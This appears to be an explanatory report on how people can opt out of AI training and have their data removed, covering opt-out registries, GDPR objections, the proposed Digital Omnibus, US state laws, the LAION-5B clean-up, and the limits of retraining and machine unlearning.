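OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool for creators, in May 2024. According to Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*, the tool would let creators claim their works and say whether OpenAI could train on them, and it was due by 2025. OpenAI said it would identify copyrighted text, images, audio and video across many sources. If it had worked, artists would not have had to find every copy of their work themselves.

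OpenAI missed the deadline for its opt-out tool, Media Manager. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) reported that the company had not mentioned the tool since August 2024, when it said the tool was in development. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) quotes a former employee who told the news site TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority." OpenAI does not appear to have released the tool since. Media Manager would have covered only OpenAI, so artists would still have had to repeat their requests to every other developer.

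### A European registry

In July 2026, the European Commission published a study that found an EU-wide registry of copyright opt-outs technically feasible. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the study proposes a pilot first, with a central search tool linked to the industry or national bodies that handle registrations. The registry would use ISCC fingerprints alongside existing identifiers such as book numbers. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, it would not store the works, sell licences or decide who owns what.

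The registry is still a proposal. The Commission has said it will consider next steps, according to *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining* from OPI, the Greek copyright office. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), written for a Commission consultation on copyright and AI that closed on 3 November, called for both an opt-out standard and an EU registry. STM, an association of academic publishers, is more doubtful. Its *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* says that a registry would be expensive and would not settle whether AI companies comply.

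CommonsDB, an EU-funded pilot, has shown that a large fingerprint registry can work. It holds more than 6.6 million verified declarations, according to *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* (Keller and Posth, 2026). These declarations cover works that are in the public domain or openly licensed, so the pilot has not tested whether developers would check a list that reduces the data they can use. People also have less reason to lie about an old painting that anyone may copy than about a photograph that somebody wants to sell.

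### California's platform for data brokers

California runs a registry for personal data that data brokers must check, but it does not cover AI developers as such. Data brokers gather and sell personal information that people did not give them directly. The state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, opened the registry in January 2026 as the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends a person's single request to more than 600 brokers.

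CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains how brokers match deletion requests to their records. The platform turns each detail a resident enters, such as an email address, into a hash, a scrambled string that is always the same for the same input. Brokers download these hashes and compare them with hashes of their own records, which they must first put into a standard format because even a stray capital letter changes the hash.

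Brokers therefore don't receive the details in readable form, but hashing alone is weak protection for short identifiers. There are at most ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so anyone with a list of ordinary hashes could hash every possible number and look for matches.

If a broker finds a match, it must delete the person's data, apart from legal exemptions, and delete the data again if it later re-collects it. If the details fit several people, the broker may keep the data but must stop selling or sharing it. This limits the harm from an uncertain match without deleting the records of people who never asked for deletion. Because of the exemptions, brokers can still keep public government records, according to JD Supra's *California's Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*.

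By July 2026, over 325,000 people had submitted requests. Registrations had passed 500,000 by late August, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). That is a large number for a new government website, but only a little over 1% of California's population.

Californians had made much less use of their older right to ask each broker separately. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* reports that nearly 150 of about 570 brokers had received no deletion requests. A DROP request takes less than ten minutes, while separate requests to 600 brokers would take 100 hours at ten minutes each.

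Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August, and CalPrivacy planned to review the first 90 days, according to Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026). The sign-up figures do not show how many requests led to deletion and how many ended as "record not found", which can mean that the broker has no data or that the matching failed.

AI developers could copy parts of this method. Hashing would work best for email addresses and phone numbers, because software can find them in ordinary text and two people rarely share one. Names are harder to match because web pages, unlike brokers' records, have no field for them. A developer would also have to read the text inside images to find the designer's résumé.

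### Who should run a registry, and who must check it

An AI company that runs its own opt-out registry knows its data best, but it benefits when few people opt out, and the project can easily lose priority, as OpenAI's Media Manager did. An independent company can serve many developers, but its registry may disappear if it runs out of money. A public body is likely to last longer, and lawmakers can give it legal powers, but it may know little about photography or software.

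Keller and Posth propose that organisations that know a field run their own registries, check claims and correct errors. Photographers, for example, could deal with people who understand photographs. A public body, preferably the EU's intellectual property office, would set standards, certify registries and let developers search them all at once. Keller and Posth helped to build CommonsDB, so they are not neutral about registries, but they acknowledge the difficulties. "Identity is the hard part", they say, because few of the institutions that hold collections have suitable digital credentials (quoted in Downes, 2026, *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*).

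Separate registries run by trade bodies suit works better than people. No trade body represents everyone who has been photographed or filmed, and splitting names and face scans among many registries would create more places where they could leak. A public agency that stores as little as possible, as California's tries to do, seems a better choice for personal data.

Developers need a duty to consult an opt-out registry, whoever runs it. California requires data brokers to consult its registry and download new requests at least every 45 days. Nobody has to check Spawning's registry or RSL Media's. CMS's *AI Training vs Copyright* (2026) says AI companies will have to follow the European Commission's planned list of opt-out methods. If that list includes a registry, it could create a similar duty in the EU, but only for copyright refusals.

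The duty to check for opt-outs should also apply to whoever builds a dataset, because one check at that stage protects people from every developer who later uses it. In September 2025, Common Crawl published the legal opt-out requests it had received from publishers because many users of its archive did not know about them (Common Crawl, 2025). It has since marked the announcement obsolete. Developers would still need to check again before each training run, because new refusals arrive after a dataset is finished.

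### People who do not know they are in the data

Critics object that registries put the work on the wrong people. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for licensed training data, said that most creators "will never even hear about" Media Manager, but that companies would use it to defend training on their work. Respondents to a UK government consultation similarly said that individuals could not manage opt-outs across many platforms and copies. Pinsent Masons reports that the government has shelved its plan, which included a possible "do not train" registry.

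A good registry can remove part of this burden. Californians who use DROP do not need to know which brokers hold their data, and someone who registers an email address with an AI registry would not need to know which pages contain it. People who use Have I Been Trained, by contrast, have to search for their pictures and may miss some. Guilds could also register their members, and parents could register their children.

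People still need to know that the registry exists before they can use it. Although DROP is backed by a law and a public agency and has had wide news coverage, nearly 99% of Californians had not signed up by late August. Not signing up, like leaving a chatbot setting unchanged, does not show that they agree to what brokers do.

Developers can remove the most harmful material, such as passport scans, without waiting for a request. A registry is more useful for material that some people would gladly share and others would not, such as a portfolio or an old blog, because developers cannot know each person's preference without being told.

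## Objecting under data protection law

Article 21 of the GDPR gives people in the EU the right to object to a developer's use of their data, whether or not a registry exists. A company that receives an objection must either stop using the data or show why it may continue. Whether the right applies depends on the legal ground the company has chosen, which for AI training is usually legitimate interest.

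### Why developers seldom rely on consent

The GDPR lets a company use personal data only on one of six grounds, and most of them do not fit web scraping. For instance, a developer has no contract with the people on the pages it copies, and no law requires it to copy those pages. That leaves consent and legitimate interest. According to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026), the EDPB thinks consent will most probably not work either, because a company that scrapes at scale cannot realistically ask each person first.

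Social networks and chatbot providers could ask their users for consent, but relying on legitimate interest suits them better. Users who consent can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, whereas under legitimate interest the company can start by using everyone's data and wait for objections.

The EDPB's July draft, Guidelines 03/2026, explains how this ground applies to scraping. The consultation has closed, but its page still offers only version 1.0, so details may change. The draft covers private companies that scrape the web to train generative AI, hire someone else to scrape it, or reuse a scraped dataset. It does not cover platforms that train on their own users' posts. Courts need not follow the guidelines, but the regulators who would handle a complaint wrote them.

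### The three conditions

A company that relies on legitimate interest must have a legitimate interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and not override the interests and rights of the people concerned.

Most developers can meet the first condition easily. The EDPB has accepted building a chatbot, detecting fraud and spotting threats to computer systems as legitimate interests. A developer that does not yet know how people will use its general-purpose model can point to a broader aim, such as commercial or scientific research.

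Necessity is harder to show when a developer crawls the web without fixed limits. PPC Land reports that narrowing the criteria to avoid scraping "a wide part of the internet" may be crucial to meeting this condition. A company building an assistant for French tax law would struggle to justify copying Polish dating profiles. A general-purpose developer can argue that it needs broad coverage, but that does not justify keeping every detail. A model can learn how people lay out a résumé even if the developer replaces the designer's real phone number with an invented one.

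Developers can do much of this work before they collect anything. The EDPB suggests that they filter out categories such as bank transactions and location data where they can, and skip sites used mainly by children. It also suggests skipping sites whose owners object to scraping through robots.txt, ai.txt or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out. After collection, developers can use software to look for data in a fixed format, such as social security numbers.

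A scraping project is most likely to fail the third condition, the balancing test. The EDPB weighs the developer's interest against people's control over their own data and the risk that they will censor themselves if they feel watched. It also considers the risk of deepfakes and of a model identifying someone who meant to write anonymously. Financial data, location data and data about children carry more weight than most other data.

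The developer must also consider what people could reasonably expect. In the EDPB's examples, users can expect AI developers to scrape their posts from a platform that is open to everyone, does not prohibit scraping, and tells users that others may scrape their posts. If a platform instead blocks scrapers and states that it does not allow the use of its users' data for AI development, those users cannot expect scraping, even if a scraper gets through.

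A robots.txt file can therefore help the passer-by in the festival photograph. Even if the newspaper wrote the file to protect its copyright, a developer that ignored it would have a weaker case for using the passer-by's face. The platform's openness is a poor guide to what the passer-by expects, because a warning on the newspaper's site reaches its readers but not the people in its pictures.

If the balance of interests goes against a developer, it can add safeguards, such as leaving out pages behind a login, setting a time limit on the data, publishing an updated list of its sources, or reducing the risk that the model memorises its training data. Revera adds a right to object or an opt-out registry. In an example from the EDPB, an organisation that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator cannot rely on legitimate interest because it adds no such safeguards.

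The text-scraping project that the EDPB would generally allow has many safeguards and, unlike real projects, uses only sources where people have manifestly made the content public themselves. The designer's referees did not publish their own phone numbers, and the parents of the child in the hospital photograph may not have put it online. A developer who scrapes most of the web cannot claim that its data fits this example.

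Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, argues that an output filter doesn't reduce the intrusion, because what the model learned stays in its parameters and the filter only hides it. This is right about models whose parameters anyone can download, since users can remove the filter. If people can reach the model only through the developer's service, most of the harm to the designer would come from strangers obtaining the phone number, so a filter that reliably prevents this protects the designer. The developer should have to show that the filter works.

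Privacy World also objects that the favourable example depends on respecting copyright opt-outs, which privacy regulators normally have no power to judge and may lack the evidence to assess. It concludes that a developer can comply mainly by keeping a good record of its efforts. Such a record is some help to people who complain, because a regulator can demand it and check whether the developer used the filters described in the record.

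### Sensitive data collected by accident

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and a few other matters. A developer that relies on legitimate interest to use such data also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as the person's explicit consent. Another exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. It might apply to someone's own blog about their depression, but it would not apply to a news story about a patient.

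A crawler cannot tell these cases apart, and a developer may discover medical details in its data only after collecting them. The EDPB draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about search engines. The court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In effect, a search engine does not break the law merely by indexing a page with sensitive data, but it has to deal with the page when someone asks.

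The EDPB thinks the same reasoning can apply to scraping if the developer did not seek the sensitive data, could not easily have detected it beforehand, and processes data much as a search engine does. Even then, the developer must set filters before collection and exclude sites likely to hold such data. It must then delete any sensitive data it finds, including when the person asks. During development, it must test whether people can extract what remains. After release, it must monitor the outputs and strengthen the filters if sensitive data appears.

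Privacy World points out a weakness in the comparison. The court's flexibility towards search engines came with a remedy: a search engine can remove a result for one person, who can check that it has gone. AI developers cannot do the same with a trained model, so the EDPB's approach is safest for developers who find and delete sensitive data before training.

Developers keep some sensitive data in their training sets on purpose. Lokke Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg University writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the examples of the Pope's religion and King Charles's cancer. A developer wants its model to be able to state these facts and will not filter them out, so it cannot say it included them by accident. For public figures, the developer would need a different exception, and the one for information that people have made public themselves will often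 apply.

### How to object

If a company relies on legitimate interest to use someone's data, that person may object, even if they have no account with the company and no rights in the document. The passer-by can object to the use of the photograph, and the referees can object to the use of their details in the designer's résumé. Parents can object on behalf of a young child.

The person must give "grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The designer might write that the résumé at a certain web address shows a home address and phone number, that strangers have made threatening calls, and that wider circulation would make this worse. The designer does not have to prove that harm has already happened. A general dislike of AI companies is a weaker ground, though a company may still accept it. Under the GDPR, people who object to direct marketing do not have to give a reason, and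 the company must always stop.

It helps to say where the data is, because a company may decline to act if it can show that it cannot identify the person in its data. This is a real possibility for a face in a crowd. If the passer-by sends the address of the newspaper's page and describes the picture, the company can find the item without scanning every face it holds. The objection should also ask for erasure, because Article 17 entitles a person who objects successfully to have the data deleted.

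The company has one month to answer an objection, or up to three if requests are complex or numerous, and normally cannot charge a fee. While the company considers whose interests prevail, the person can demand under Article 18 that it do little more than store the data. This matters if a training run is about to start, because training on the data before the objection is decided could make the objection pointless.

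To refuse an objection, the company must demonstrate "compelling legitimate grounds" that override the person's interests, or show that it needs the data for a legal claim. This is a higher standard than the balancing test it applied before scraping, when it could argue that training needs a great deal of text. It now has to justify using this person's data despite their reasons for objecting, which is hard when one résumé among billions of documents adds almost nothing to a model. A company has a better case against a senator who objects to the use of news reports about a vote, because the public has an interest in being able to learn the voting record from a model. If the company refuses, it must explain why and tell the person that they can complain to a regulator or go to court.

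A company could argue that the difficulty of finding one person's data is a compelling reason to refuse an objection. Regulators should be slow to accept this, since the company chose to collect the data without recording whose it was. The argument is stronger when the person gives only a common name, for the same reasons that name-matching registries were so inaccurate. It is weaker when the person supplies a web address.

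Companies can avoid most of these disputes by accepting every objection without asking for reasons. That also helps them pass the balancing test. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026) advises that developers are significantly more likely to pass if they combine opt-out tools with measures such as filtering and published source lists.

### Objecting after training

An objection works best before training starts. The EDPB accepts that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model, and it counts this difficulty against them in the balancing test.

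Even if an objection comes late, the company must remove the person's data from its stored datasets unless it has grounds to refuse, and it must not use the data to train the next model. To comply, it has to store enough information to recognise the data if its crawler finds the same page again. For the designer, the page's address and a fingerprint of the image would be enough.

The objection may also apply to the existing model if that model still contains the person's data. Whether it does, and what removal would involve, are technical as well as legal questions. Even if the company leaves the parameters unchanged, it can often block outputs that reveal the person's details. A company that says it has "accepted" a late objection could be referring to its stored copies, its next model or its current model's answers, so the person should ask what it will do about each.

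### Meta's use of public posts

Europe's best-known test of legitimate interest began in 2024, when Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that from 26 June it would train AI on their public posts. Meta relied on legitimate interest and offered users a form to object. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which is Meta's lead regulator because the company has its EU headquarters in Ireland, asked for a delay, and Meta paused the plan in mid-June. The Irish regulator then asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, which the board adopted that December.

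Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with training. The Irish regulator published a statement on 21 May listing what Meta had changed. Moerel describes a clearer notice, an easier objection form, longer advance warning and a promise to keep the form available for more than a year. Meta also agreed to remove identifying details and to filter its training data and the model's outputs. Training was due to begin on 27 May.

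A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale of North Rhine-Westphalia, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public posts. The court refused on 23 May. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI, that this required large amounts of data that Meta could not reliably anonymise in full, and that no less intrusive method would work as well. In weighing Meta's interest against those of its users, the court gave weight to Meta's plan to use only public posts, which search engines could already find. Meta had announced the plan in 2024 and informed its users, who could object or make their posts private. It had also committed to leaving out direct identifiers such as names and email addresses.

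The court accepted that the data would include posts about other people, children and sensitive subjects, but did not think this changed the balance of interests. Its reasoning is weakest for those other people, because only the user who posted a picture can make it private, not a friend who appears in it. The ruling was also provisional. The court had to decide within days, on a summary examination of the law, without a full trial.

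Other regulators mostly accepted the Irish regulator's approach. Hamburg's data protection authority had started an urgent procedure against it, but dropped the procedure to keep the EU's position consistent. In September 2025, the UK's regulator allowed LinkedIn to train on members' data with similar safeguards. According to Moerel, the Dutch authority raised serious concerns about LinkedIn's plan but did not follow them up. Moerel concludes that European regulators now more or less agree that platforms may train on their users' content if they provide safeguards and an opt-out.

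A new dispute began in October 2026, when Meta revised its commercial terms for business accounts. Cole (2026) reports in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* that the terms let Meta use content from websites that businesses had connected to their accounts, including for training. After artists and small firms protested, Meta moved the starting date from 30 October to 20 November, then removed the word "train" from the list of uses and limited the list to advertising and business products. The revised terms still allow Meta to use the content to develop those products, which could involve AI, so removing "train" does not rule out using the content for AI.

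Students pictured in a pottery studio's classes can object under the GDPR to Meta's use of the pictures, even if the studio accepts the terms and connects its site to Instagram. The studio would have to rely on copyright to object to the use of its photographs of bowls.

Cole describes two Instagram users who filled in Meta's objection form, which asks for a reason, and received emails approving their objections. This suggests Meta does not check the reasons very strictly, though two cases are weak evidence. Cole, whose accounts are based in the United States, tried the form while appearing to browse from London and then Belgium, but got an error saying it was available only in certain regions. Cole suspected that access depends on where someone created the account. If so, a person who opened an account in Chicago and later moved to Brussels may have to write to Meta instead of using the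 form.

### The proposed change to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws that would add provisions on AI training to the GDPR. EU governments agreed on their own version in the Council on 21 October 2026. The table compares both versions with current law, using Moerel's account of the Commission's proposal and Cornelißen's (2026) account of the Council's text in *Daten-Omnibus*.

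| | GDPR today | Commission proposal | Council position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Possible, but the GDPR does not mention AI | A new article confirms that developers may rely on it | A new article confirms it |
| Right to refuse | Article 21, with reasons, and the company may be able to refuse | Unconditional opt-out | The existing Article 21 right |
| Sensitive data collected by accident | No specific exception | New exception, with a duty to remove the data or keep it from coming out | Similar exception, limited to incidental leftovers |

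In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities advised that there was no need for a new article adding legitimate interest as a ground for AI training, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. If lawmakers kept the article, the authorities wanted clear rules on the balancing test and the right to object, and more transparency. In April, member states opposed the article altogether, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By October the article was back in the Council's version, but without the Commission's unconditional opt-out.

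Supporters of the package want clearer law and lower costs. Many developers already rely on legitimate interest, but they cannot be sure that every regulator and court will accept this basis. Cornelißen notes that the new article would settle the question. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, said that the measures "will reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Employers' groups had wanted more, and their *Joint Business Statement* (SPCR, 2026), issued by the Czech industry confederation with associations from other countries, called the Council's June draft unacceptable because it had moved too far from the Commission's aim of simplifying the rules.

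noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's position "digital expropriation". The group argues that any use of personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, including the use of decades-old posts and of data about people who were never customers. It expects large US companies to gain most because they hold the most data. It also complains that the Commission chose a fast-track procedure without assessing the effect on fundamental rights.

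The disagreement is over whether companies would still have to balance their interests against people's rights. Cornelißen reads the text as keeping the balancing test, because the new article refers to the GDPR's existing legitimate-interest clause, which contains the test. That seems the better reading of the words. But if the law names AI training as something a company may do on this ground, it becomes harder for a regulator to find that a particular company may not. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, puts the worry more carefully than noyb does, as a risk of creating a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable.

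noyb also argues that the Council's reference to Article 21 adds nothing, since that article applies anyway. This is true when a company relies on legitimate interest. However, Cornelißen reports that under the Council's text the right to object would apply to AI processing on any legal ground. Today people cannot use Article 21 against a company that relies on a contract with them, for example, so the reference could add something for chatbot users. It would add nothing for people on scraped web pages.

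The Commission's unconditional opt-out would clearly improve on the present law for someone who wants to refuse. The designer could say no, and a company would have no grounds to argue. Moerel nevertheless opposes it for scraped data. Offering it to everyone on the internet would require a global database, which Moerel considers impossible in practice, and people who did not register would lose protection. Moerel asks whether a company could then do as it liked with the data of an elderly grandmother who forgot to refuse.

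The grandmother example is a good reason not to rely on opt-outs alone, but the Commission's text would also require enhanced safeguards, whether or not anyone objects. An unconditional right to object would not need a global database. People could send a developer a web address, as they can now, but without having to explain why they object. Moerel prefers the approach of GPT-NL, a Dutch language model. Its makers use data that organisations have opted in to provide, and keep personal information only about public figures with a Wikipedia page. This protects people who never hear about AI training, but leaves developers with much less data.

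The Council's text also includes a new rule on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other direct identifiers. This rule could matter as much as the article on AI. Pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot work out whom it describes. A developer that bought data it could not link to individuals would therefore have no duty to accept objections to its use, although the seller would.

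*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany had complained about weak protection for trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, and was not voting for stronger rights. In *KI* (2026), published a month earlier, noyb accused the German government of seeking to restrict people's rights to information and correction against AI companies.

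None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must agree on its own version before negotiations with the Council can start. Rudl expects them to start in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), and in October the political groups were still far from agreement (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The negotiations with the Council could bring back the unconditional opt-out. Until a new law takes effect, people who object have to give reasons.

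### State laws in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 21. State privacy laws typically let residents see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale, targeted advertising, and automated profiling used in important decisions such as loan approvals. They usually do not let residents opt out of having their data used to train a model.

Most of these laws also exempt publicly available information, so they don't cover many scraped pages. California's ordinary right to deletion covers data that a business collected from the person, so it would not help the designer against a developer that scraped the résumé from a slide-sharing site. An early draft of California's rules on automated decisions would have let people opt out of having their data used to train certain systems, but CalPrivacy dropped that part in 2025.

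State law gives people a little more protection when a company already holds their data. Many states require a company to get consent before using data for a purpose that is incompatible with what it originally told people. A photo-storage service that never mentioned AI might therefore need permission to train on old albums, but it can avoid this requirement for new photographs by changing its privacy policy before collecting them. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies to state in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models, but this requirement does not let residents refuse that use.

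A company that operates in both Europe and the United States can give users in each place very different choices. When Cole opened Meta's privacy settings from the United States, the options to object did not appear.

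## Removing a person's data and checking that it is gone

A developer that accepts an objection still has to find and delete the data. By then the designer's résumé may be in several places controlled by different organisations.

| Place | Who can remove the data | What removal achieves | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source page | The uploader or site host | Crawlers that visit later find nothing | Copies on other sites and in archives |
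| Web archive | The archive, such as Common Crawl | Nobody can take the page from the archive again | Datasets that curators have already built |
| Dataset | The curator, and each downloader for their own copy | Later downloaders do not get the item | Copies that earlier downloaders do not clean |
| Next training run | The developer | The new model does not learn from the item | The model already in use |
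| Trained model | The developer, and anyone else who has a copy | The model stops revealing the data, if the method works | Traces in the parameters |

The designer should usually take down the source page first, because a crawler that still finds the résumé there can put it back into a dataset that the curator has just cleaned. Before taking the page down, the designer should note its address and keep the exact image file. A curator can use the address to find the entry and the file's fingerprint to find identical copies, and both work much better than a name alone.

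### What happened to the copies of LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION took the dataset offline at once and asked everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links (LAION, 2024). It released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024.

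LAION could find the images without opening them because it had fingerprinted every picture in early 2023 for a different security purpose. Two child protection organisations supplied about 16 million fingerprints of known illegal images and links, and Thiel supplied more. LAION removed the 2,236 links that matched. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because the pictures might reveal private information about children.

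People with an old copy could clean it by deleting every entry that was missing from the new version. This was safer than publishing a list of the 2,236 links, which would have served as a directory of abuse images. LAION had also used a broader filter to remove tens of millions of other entries, so comparing the versions did not show which of the removed entries were illegal. Curators who delete personal data face the same problem, since a public list of the pages people wanted removed would lead strangers to those pages. They can reduce the risk by releasing many deletions together with other changes.

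LAION could only urge people to switch to the new version, and had no way to check whether they did. It now asks people who download the new version to state their affiliation, which should make it easier to tell them about later deletions. CommonPool's curators would face an even larger task, since Hong and colleagues report 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its related datasets, half a million of them in October 2024.

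Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel's report recommended withdrawing those models where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The company Runway later removed one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it.

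LAION's clean-up took place under close to the best conditions for deleting material from a public dataset. The material was illegal, the press was watching, and specialists already had lists of the images' digital fingerprints. Nobody keeps such a list for ordinary résumés or festival photographs.

### When a trained model holds personal data

Deleting the résumé from every dataset may not end the developer's duties under the GDPR, because the trained model may also contain personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB concluded that a trained model is not always anonymous, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in its parameters.

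Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it is insignificant for every person in the training data. This covers both extracting the data directly from the model and obtaining it through questions, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost and the available technology. One memorised résumé could therefore be enough to bring a model under the GDPR. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice can never count as anonymous.

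Regulators may expect much tougher testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use. The European Data Protection Board warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. If a company says that its model is anonymous but cannot document effective measures, a regulator may find that it has failed in its duty of accountability, even if the regulator has not extracted any personal data from the model.

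A developer has a strong incentive to claim that its model is anonymous. If it trained on personal data unlawfully but can show that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, and the unlawful training should not affect that operation. People who objected could still complain about the training, but they would have no claim under the GDPR to have the model changed. In a presentation, the EDPB secretariat (2025) added that "the bar is high" for such a model.

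Courts have since considered a similar question in copyright cases. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that simple prompts, such as asking for a song's chorus, were enough to convince the court that the model contained the lyrics. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?*, the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores a simplified version of a work. The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026. The Suno judgment is not final, and OpenAI's case is on appeal (Reed Smith, *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, 2026).

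A UK court reached a different result in a case between the picture agency Getty and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes the UK court's finding that the model's parameters had never contained an infringing copy. But the UK court had seen no evidence that the model had memorised any of the works, whereas the Munich court had seen a model reproduce the lyrics, so some of the disagreement may be about the facts.

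None of these judgments decides when a model contains personal data, but the Munich court's reasoning resembles the EDPB's, since both depend on what people can get out of a model rather than how it stores the information. Hamburg's data protection authority had earlier held that language models do not contain personal data, but it reportedly abandoned that view at the Cologne hearing on Meta in May 2025. An EU-wide ruling may take some time if the Court of Justice follows Szpunar's advice not to rule on training in the case before it.

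### Retraining

The surest way to remove the résumé's influence from a model is to delete the résumé from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls this the gold standard but says it takes too much computing power for modern language models. Developers are therefore unlikely to repeat a training run over trillions of tokens to remove one phone number.

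However, developers regularly train new models, and leaving a résumé out of the next run takes almost no effort. This works only if the next model starts from scratch. If the developer trains the old model further, or trains the new one on text that the old model wrote, the phone number could carry over. People who object should therefore ask whether the next model will start from new parameters.

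Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation, sharded retraining, in 2021. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for example by a vote. A document can affect only the model trained on its shard. If a developer with 20 equal shards deletes one document, it has to retrain only one model, on a twentieth of the data.

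The saving shrinks quickly as deletion requests accumulate. If each deletion falls at random on one of 20 shards, the probability that a given shard is unaffected after *n* deletions is (19/20)^*n*. After 50 deletions that is about 8%, so on average about 92% of the shards are affected.

| Random deletions | Shards affected, on average | Share of the training to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
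| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

These figures assume that the developer handles the requests in one batch. If it retrained a shard after each of the 50 requests, it would do two and a half times the work of a full training run. One request can also affect several shards if copies of the résumé are in different ones.

Using more shards reduces the amount of retraining. With 1,000 shards, 50 deletions would affect only about 5% of them. But each model would then learn from a thousandth of the data, and the developer would have to run all 1,000 to combine their predictions. This might be acceptable for a simple classifier that sorts emails, but it is a poor fit for a chatbot, which needs broad training and would have to run every model for each token it writes.

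Developers can get some of the same benefit from the order of training. If a developer uses customers' chats only in post-training, it can save a copy of the model from just before that stage. To delete a chat, it would go back to the saved copy and repeat post-training without that chat. This takes far less computing than starting again because it avoids repeating pretraining, which takes the most. It doesn't help the designer, whose résumé was in the scraped pages used for pretraining.

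### Approximate unlearning and output filters

Approximate unlearning is meant to change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. The most direct methods reverse ordinary training. One of them, gradient ascent, adjusts the parameters to make the correct next token less likely in the documents to be forgotten. Since this can damage the model's other abilities, developers usually also train on a sample of other documents to preserve them.

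Some unlearning methods leave the model's parameters unchanged. A developer can add hidden instructions that steer the model away from a subject, or use a second model to lower the probability of certain words as the main model generates text. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that such methods do not remove anything, because the original model remains intact. Anyone with the parameters can run it without the additions.

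An output filter that blocks the designer's phone number has the same limitation. The developer has to keep the number, or a code computed from it, to recognise it. The filter must also catch the number when the model spells it out in words or puts it in a table. The EDPB accepts that such measures can make it harder to obtain personal data by asking the model questions, but notes that they may not reduce the risk that someone who has the model itself will extract the data directly.

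### Whether unlearned data stays gone

Hu and colleagues tested five unlearning methods that change a model's parameters. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a language model until it had memorised these details. They then used each method to remove some of the details from the model, and tried to recover what had been removed.

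Their attack exploited the way the methods work. After one version of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with nonsense. The researchers then looked at the probabilities it gave to letters and digits, and recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by choosing the least likely character at each step. The unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking, where they were as easy to identify as at the top. If the model had forgotten a postcode, the correct characters would have no special position.

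The 97% figure is the highest and comes from invented data that the model was deliberately trained to memorise. The attack also needs access to the model's probabilities, which users of an ordinary chat window don't have. Even so, the result is strong evidence against treating these methods as deletion for models that people can download. The researchers describe their attack as simple and expect better ones to recover more.

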